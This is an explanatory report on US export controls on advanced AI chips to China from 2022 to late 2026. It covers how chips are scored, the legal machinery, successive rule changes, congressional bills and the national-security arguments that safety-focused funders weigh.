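# US export controls on AI chips to China and the dispute among AI safety funders over supporting them

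## AI chips, computing power and how an export control works

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. This requirement is an export control, a legal rule that forbids sending a listed item to certain buyers or countries without permission. Donors who fund work to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe disagree about this control. Some consider it a success because it may allow more time for safety work and give the US government something to bargain with. Others worry that it may push the United States and China into an arms race over a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

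The largest of these safety-focused funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Moskovitz has also funded some of them since 2026.

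The US government justified the controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began the policy with a 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule cites China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces.

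### What the chips do

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. To use the model, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers billions of times. An ordinary processor does a modest number of these calculations at once, while an AI chip does many thousands. The American company Nvidia designed most of the chips in the dispute, such as the H20, the H200 and the Blackwell generation. Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative.

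Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run AI systems. In training, chips pass huge quantities of text or other data through a model and adjust its weights after each batch to improve its predictions. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the compute used in the largest runs had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Researchers also use compute before such a run, to test many candidate designs in smaller experiments. After release, the model uses more compute each time it answers a user's question, a process engineers call inference.

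A country short of chips therefore has to choose between training a bigger model, running more experiments and serving more users. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a think-tank report partly funded by Open Philanthropy, argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because experiments uncover methods that make later models better and cheaper. It also concedes that the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a shortage delays a capability more than it prevents it.

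### Where the supply chain narrows

Governments seeking some control over AI turned to hardware because chips are physical objects and, as Egan points out, come from a narrow, specialised supply chain. Ideas about how to build AI are harder to control because they spread through papers, job changes and conversation.

US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips, using software that also comes mostly from US firms. The chips are made in Taiwan, where TSMC produces both of Nvidia's recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100, H200 and H20) and Blackwell. TSMC depends on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor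 and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States makes much of the rest. A Carnegie Endowment article on US chip exports therefore lists Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the few countries without which export controls would not work.

The United States and its allies control chipmaking equipment separately from the chips, and the two controls support each other. If China could buy the machines freely, it could in time make the chips it may not buy. McGuire reports that SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, was stuck in late 2025 at the "7-nanometre" generation of production, which Nvidia last used for the A100 of 2020. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations, which fit more transistors into the same area.)

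A shortage at any one step limits the whole output. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in 2025, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. Controls on other steps are less effective. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in China and judge that these will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. They want the allies to restrict upgrades and servicing of machines China already owns, as well as new sales. On these accounts, memory limited output more than the printing of dies did.

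### The legal machinery

According to a contributor to *Export Control as National Security Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, many features of the American system took shape in the 1940s. Its central idea is still that security comes from denying supply. The present legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. It covers "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products that also have military uses. Cremean (2025), in the law-journal note *AI Export Controls*, distinguishes it from the State Department's weapons controls and the Treasury's financial sanctions.

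BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Act and can change them quickly, because the Act exempts them from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments. When BIS eased the policy on the H200 in January 2026, the new rule took effect on the day of publication.

A company that wants to ship AI chips from California to Shanghai first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of restricted items that covers AI chips under entry 3A090. If the chip fits the technical description in that entry, the company needs a licence. Otherwise, it can usually ship without one, unless another rule applies because of who the buyer is or what the chip is for.

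A licence requirement is not a ban, and an exporter's chances depend largely on the policy officials use to review the application. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while either outcome is possible under "case-by-case review". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review but kept them on the control list. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must check each shipment, and the computing power that goes to China in a given product may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product.

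Export controls also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy, and sellers may need a licence to supply them with even ordinary goods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes this as the main approach of the first Trump administration, which put Huawei on the list. Listed companies can avoid the restrictions by trading through subsidiaries that are not on the list. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but then suspended the measure. BIS added 143 names to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

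An export control can also depend on how a chip will be used. Since 2022 a seller has needed a licence for certain items, including chips too weak for the control list, if they are going into a Chinese "supercomputer" above a set size. This rule is hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), alleges that the Chinese company Tencent installed H20 chips in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the rule.

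Export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and a Chinese designer could order from the same factory. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US regulations to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists the versions of the rule in a table. Each version specifies an American input, a type of foreign product, and a destination or end user. Since advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, a processor designed in Shenzhen and made by TSMC in Taiwan can need a US licence without passing through the United States.

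However, the factory has to know whose chip it is making. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Under rules from January 2025, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or the finished product has fewer than about 30 billion transistors.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the same rule to chipmaking machines from other countries. This use of the rule causes the most friction with allies, whose companies lose the sales. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on equipment sales to China, recommends using the rule to ban sales of allied machines to anywhere in China if allied governments will not do so themselves.

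### How the rules score a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance. The full definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

Total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

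The score includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Data sheets already count this way, so in practice the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which measures how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the bit length often doubles the speed, and multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher for that reason alone. A score of 4,800 puts a data-centre chip on the control list whatever its other features. The rule gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

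Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a score of 4,992, just over the threshold. At 16 bits the chip does 312 trillion, and the score is the same. The data sheet also lists 1,248 trillion operations with sparsity (skipping zeros in the data), but the rule counts only performance without it. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations and discloses only in a footnote that this figure relies on sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, for a score of 15,832. A Bernstein Research report cited by the South China Morning Post gives the same number.

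Nvidia built the H20 for China after BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. A leaked slide reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the chip's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
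| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |

The H20's score is about half the 4,800 limit, but the chip came much closer to the limits for weaker chips. These also depend on "performance density", the score divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, so that they catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a score of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is 1.6 or more, and a chip with a score of at least 1,600 needs one if its density is 3.2 or more. The H20's score is 32 points below 2,400. Its density is 2.9, based on Nvidia's published die area of about 814 square millimetres for this generation, which is below the 3.2 limit. For chips with a density of 5.92 or more, a score of 1,600 is enough for the strictest category. IFP's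 *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) seems to use that 1,600 figure when it puts the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, since the H200's score is only 3.3 times 4,800.

The score is less reliable for comparing chips from different generations. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot, and the rule uses the number format that gives the highest score. By IFP's figures, the newest Blackwell chip scores 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. As of December 2025, IFP had found no company using the 4-bit hardware at full speed to train a leading model, so the higher score overstated the chip's advantage over Hopper chips for that kind of training.

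### Why a low-scoring chip can run models well

Total processing performance measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, which is usually what limits training. During training, the chip works on many examples at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in a large number of calculations. When the chip runs a trained model, it first processes the user's whole question at once, and arithmetic is again the limit. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Most of its arithmetic units are idle during these fetches, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move in and out of memory per second.

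A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 48 times a second, which limits a single user's answer to 48 tokens a second. An H20 moves 4.0 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 57 tokens. The H20 is almost a fifth faster at this job, although its score is 15 percent of the H100's.

SemiAnalysis reached a similar figure, over 20 percent, before the H20 went into mass production. *Ban the H20*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also gives the H20 a 20 percent advantage in peak speed, but specifies small batches, meaning few users at a time. With many users, the chip reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Tom's Hardware rates the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. The upper figure is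 exactly the ratio of the two chips' scores, so it applies to work limited by arithmetic and not to writing answers.

Since December 2024, sellers have needed a licence to send China high-bandwidth memory on its own, but that control does not apply to the same memory inside a finished processor. Chinese buyers could therefore still get it without a licence in the H20, which carried 96 gigabytes, until the US government began requiring licences for that chip too in 2025. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review only for chips, such as the H200, with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

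## The American rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States has rewritten its controls on AI chips about once a year since 2022. Under President Biden, each revision made them stricter. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened them. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200 in December, and restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres outside China in November 2026.

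### The first controls, October 2022

In August 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. The general rules followed on 7 October and covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

Under those rules a chip needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of these links matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass each other partial results. Sellers also needed a licence to supply American equipment to Chinese factories that could make advanced chips (for processors, the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer). Americans needed a licence to help those factories,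 even if the equipment came from another country.

BIS said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. It did not mention the danger that most concerns safety-focused funders, an AI system escaping human control.

The rules still allowed Chinese factories to buy machines for making older kinds of chip, and Chinese companies to buy AI chips through subsidiaries abroad or rent them from foreign data centres. Nvidia could also sell China any chip that failed only one of the two tests. Within weeks it offered the A800, a version of the A100 that did arithmetic just as fast but had its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

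### Closing the gaps, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added the density limits described above. Slower links no longer exempted a chip, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the agency's reason as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules. BIS again cited China's military modernisation.

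BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rules by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. The agency issued two further rules on the same day, according to a summary in the National Law Review. One covered chipmaking equipment, and the other added companies to the Entity List, including the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

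Renting chips in data centres abroad and using them over a network remained legal. BIS asked for public comments on whether to regulate this remote access, but did not restrict it for another three years. Nvidia could also still design chips to fit under the new limits, as it did with the H20.

The next package, in December 2024, concerned China's ability to make its own chips and introduced the controls on high-bandwidth memory and foreign-made machines described above. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to impair the ability of countries and companies of concern to produce advanced chips. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, count 140 additions to the Entity List. BIS also removed three companies from a programme that lets approved foreign factories receive controlled goods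 without a separate licence for each shipment.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The December package was one of several that BIS issued around the change of president, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in Biden's last days in office, which would have required a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere.

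The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could keep buying freely. Most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of fewer than about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier, and licence applications for exports to them still faced a presumption of denial. BIS also used the rule to control the weights of the most powerful AI models for the first time, but exempted weights that the developer had published.

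The government's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Like industry and allied governments before it, the agency argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries placed in the second tier. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the administration promised a replacement but never fully worked out what it would be. For the next year and a half, companies could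 not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts restated older guidance.

### The H20 ban and the 15 percent deal

The Trump administration was at first stricter on China than Biden's had been. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia, again by letter, that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 there. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (its main strength in running models) or its interconnect speed. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, needed a licence too.

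The ban lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

In August the White House added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

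The deal also changed the purpose of a licence. The government had previously justified each decision by the military risk of the sale, but it was now earning money from sales of the same chip it had blocked in April on security grounds.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Some members of Congress wanted to limit the president's discretion. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill left it out. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the omission to lobbying that Nvidia led and the White House backed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026)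 reports that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

On 8 December 2025, within days of that defeat, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent. He said the policy would protect national security while supporting American jobs and manufacturing. The offer excluded the newer Blackwell chips, but it was still a much larger concession than the one on the H20, because the H200's performance score is almost seven times as high.

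BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, adds conditions to the case-by-case review and volume cap described above. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers so that it does not rent the chips to a company barred from buying them.

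The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. Each shipment from Taiwan must stop in the United States for required testing before going on to China, and in January Trump placed a 25 percent duty on such chips as they enter the country. An import duty is not formally an export tax, so this arrangement is easier to defend in court than the one for the H20.

Most of these sales seem to have stopped. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

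In June 2026 the US government also briefly used its export powers on AI models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Until then the controls had in practice applied to chips, memory and manufacturing equipment, because BIS never enforced the part of the Diffusion Rule that covered model weights.

### Data centres outside China, November 2026

The H200 policy dealt with chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies could use better chips located elsewhere. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese customer, even if shipping those chips to the customer would have required a licence.

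Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, it needs a licence at that point. Officials review applications case by case.

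Computing power counts as significant above 12 million points of total processing performance. An H200 scores 15,832 points, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The newest Blackwell chips score 60,000 each, so it takes more than 200. The rule therefore covers a Chinese developer that rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia, but not one that rents 700. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator cannot get around this by dividing the chips among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share their workload over a network.

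BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows its users. It considers these systems less of a threat to national security than training advanced models. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to close a gap by stopping companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule itself lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of models trained with such computing power. The Treasury Department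 and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the press release, although BIS normally does this work.

How far the rule changed the law is disputed. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". If those claims are correct, some operators may face legal risk for business that Wiley, another law firm, says was lawful at the time.

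The November rule made three other changes:

- Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a processor they make for a designer in a restricted country is not an AI chip. This tightens the due-diligence rule of January 2025.
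- BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### The three bills in the 2027 defence bill

BIS made all these changes without a vote in Congress, and a president can reverse them the same way. Three bills would write parts of the policy into law. Their supporters attached them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Banks put one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected that month to the plan to include all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

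The defence bill was in trouble for other reasons. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 because most Democrats opposed the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. Support for the chip measures came from both parties and grew in the autumn as lawmakers looked into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed.

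The House of Representatives published the negotiated text on 8 December as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is more than 4,000 pages long and includes all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote within the week. As of 9 December the bill had not become law.

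The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which means until at least mid-2028 if it becomes law in December. Nvidia already cannot sell these chips to China because BIS presumes that it will deny a licence, but the administration can still decide to grant one. In August 2025 Trump said that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and the bill would remove that option. For other advanced chips, which would include the H200, Faisal reports that Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the final text also orders the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. That would prevent a later administration from simply withdrawing the November rule.

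**The Chip Security Act** deals with smuggling. By Faisal's account, it would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Location tracking is a form of location verification, a technical check that a chip is still in the country its sale was licensed for. Nvidia has started to do something similar on its own. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track them for government audits.

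**The MATCH Act** concerns chipmaking equipment, and allied companies would bear much of the cost. ASML, for example, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The act would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, the United States would restrict the sales itself. An early version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed this to a licence requirement. McGuire considers the final text softer than the original, although it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that the equipment measure might slip to the following year, but the text released that evening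 included it.

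## The case for controls from national security and competition

Many supporters of the three bills in the defence bill are concerned about rivalry between states rather than AI escaping human control. They argue that the United States should keep its best chips from China because China's government uses AI to strengthen its armed forces and watch its citizens, and American chips help it do both. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Chris McGuire worked on them at the National Security Council. David Feith, a former senior director for technology at the council, is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Chris Miller wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry.

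Their argument combines four claims:

- AI strengthens weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations.
- Chips sold to civilian companies end up helping the military.
- AI supports surveillance and repression.
- Computing power is the largest advantage the United States and its allies have over China in AI.

It is possible to accept one of these and reject another, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

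### What AI does for an army

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using supercomputers for the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as nuclear powers have long done. The bureau said China was also using AI in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals.

One public commenter on the rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

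In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argued that AI makes "personalized warfare" possible. His main example was Israel's attack on Iran in 2025, when strikes on the first night hit dozens of military and nuclear leaders. He also cited the autonomous drones that Ukraine launched from inside Russia against strategic aircraft. Both operations show how much an attacker gains from precise targeting, but they are weaker evidence for controlling chips because neither shows that the attacker needed many top-end processors.

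McGuire said in Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that AI could handle an army's logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders and eventually pilot military vehicles. He also thinks the country with the better AI will have the advantage in cyber operations.

The most direct evidence of what China's military wants is its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), the PLA asked for drone swarms, satellite-targeting algorithms and undersea sensors that might track American submarines. The PLA also wants software that helps commanders make decisions, perhaps to make up for inexperienced officers.

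Many of the requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting with many ideas. The requests list what a unit hoped to buy, but not whether it worked. Bresnick concedes that some military AI, especially software that recognises objects in images, may not need advanced chips. He therefore does not expect stricter controls to hold back all of China's military AI, and describes them as a way to give the Pentagon more time.

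### How civilian chips reach the military

The chip rules apply to every buyer in China, including civilian companies, because military sales are hard to separate from civilian ones. BIS says military-civil fusion has made this much harder, since exporters often cannot tell which sales will have only civilian uses.

American chips can help the PLA in two ways. The simpler is for the PLA to buy them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a military laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips.

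*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies and institutions through more than 3,800 procurement records. In some of the records, American chips were disguised inside "domestic" Chinese servers. The paper finds that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the Chinese military from getting the chips. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, published by The Wire China, reports that military bodies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800.

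Nvidia answers that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than these documents mention (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*). This is a fair point about training, since sixteen H100s can run a good model but are far too few to train a leading one. Small orders are also the easiest to smuggle, so direct purchases provide only limited support for blocking large commercial sales.

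The other way is for a Chinese company to train an AI model on American chips and the military to then adopt it. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has trained on Nvidia hardware. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for tasks that included translation and flight-path analysis, and another wanted a cyber training system capable of "intelligent attack". DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the PLA can use them without a contract with the company.

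This second argument is stronger because it applies to the large civilian sales that the controls block. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Even if he is right, the PLA could benefit from a model that a civilian company trained on those chips.

The documents do not show how much a better model would add to China's military strength, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot measure how extensively the PLA uses American chips. Chip controls also do not prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese developers have reportedly used this method.

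### Surveillance and repression

In 2022, BIS cited human rights abuses that included China's use of AI to track and monitor its citizens. Officials must consider human rights when they review licence applications.

When commenters raised the issue in 2023, BIS pointed to Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2019 the United States had put the region's public security bureau and eighteen of its local bureaus on the Entity List for their part in mass detention and high-tech surveillance.

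Feith argues that AI will greatly extend such surveillance. A government could combine a person's voice recordings, location, purchases, medical records and social contacts, and use them to influence or coerce that person. He also worries that China will export these systems to other governments.

The surveillance in Xinjiang is better evidence of the Chinese government's intentions than of the importance of advanced chips. It was under way before Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so it did not depend on the chips that the United States now controls. Facial recognition is also a form of computer vision, which Bresnick says can often run on weaker hardware. Advanced chips would matter more for the system Feith describes, in which AI reads and interprets everything the state collects about millions of people. The surveillance argument for chip controls therefore rests mostly on a forecast.

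### Computing power as the main American advantage

The first three claims explain why stronger Chinese AI would be harmful. The fourth explains why the United States chose to act on chips.

In his December 2025 analysis, McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, with computing power the one exception. Feith makes a weaker claim but also expects computing power to be the decisive factor. He told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Sullivan said in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that China's main constraint was chips rather than power, money or talent.

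McGuire told Mallaby that in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, officials based their reasoning on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more computing power. Some officials were certain that the pattern would continue, and McGuire thought it a strong possibility, but all of them believed the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what". That is true only if the controls would do little harm should chips turn out to matter less, which critics dispute.

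Sullivan expects that Tencent and Alibaba would use H200s to build data centres abroad and sell access to Chinese models around the world. McGuire had found no evidence of any large AI chip cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

In his December 2025 opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, Miller asks which layer of the industry the United States should control. Limits on chipmaking equipment hurt toolmakers but protect American chip producers from Chinese competition, while limits on chips hurt Nvidia but protect American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Miller argues that cloud companies often earn margins above the 25 percent fee Trump wanted on H200 sales, so the United States could lose more from Chinese competition in cloud services than it gained from the fee.

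Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, which helps explain why they backed the GAIN AI Act. Their support is therefore weak evidence for the security argument. The act's supporters in Congress included both Jim Banks, a Trump ally, and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren. Conservative groups outside Congress have made a similar case. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* presents a ban on selling advanced AI chips and manufacturing equipment to China as a "truly America First strategy".

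### From a fixed lead to the largest possible lead

Sullivan later wrote in Foreign Affairs that American policy had assumed for decades that China would remain a few steps behind. Export controls followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead and could sell older technology as newer versions appeared.

Three weeks before the first chip controls, Sullivan (2022) announced a different goal in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

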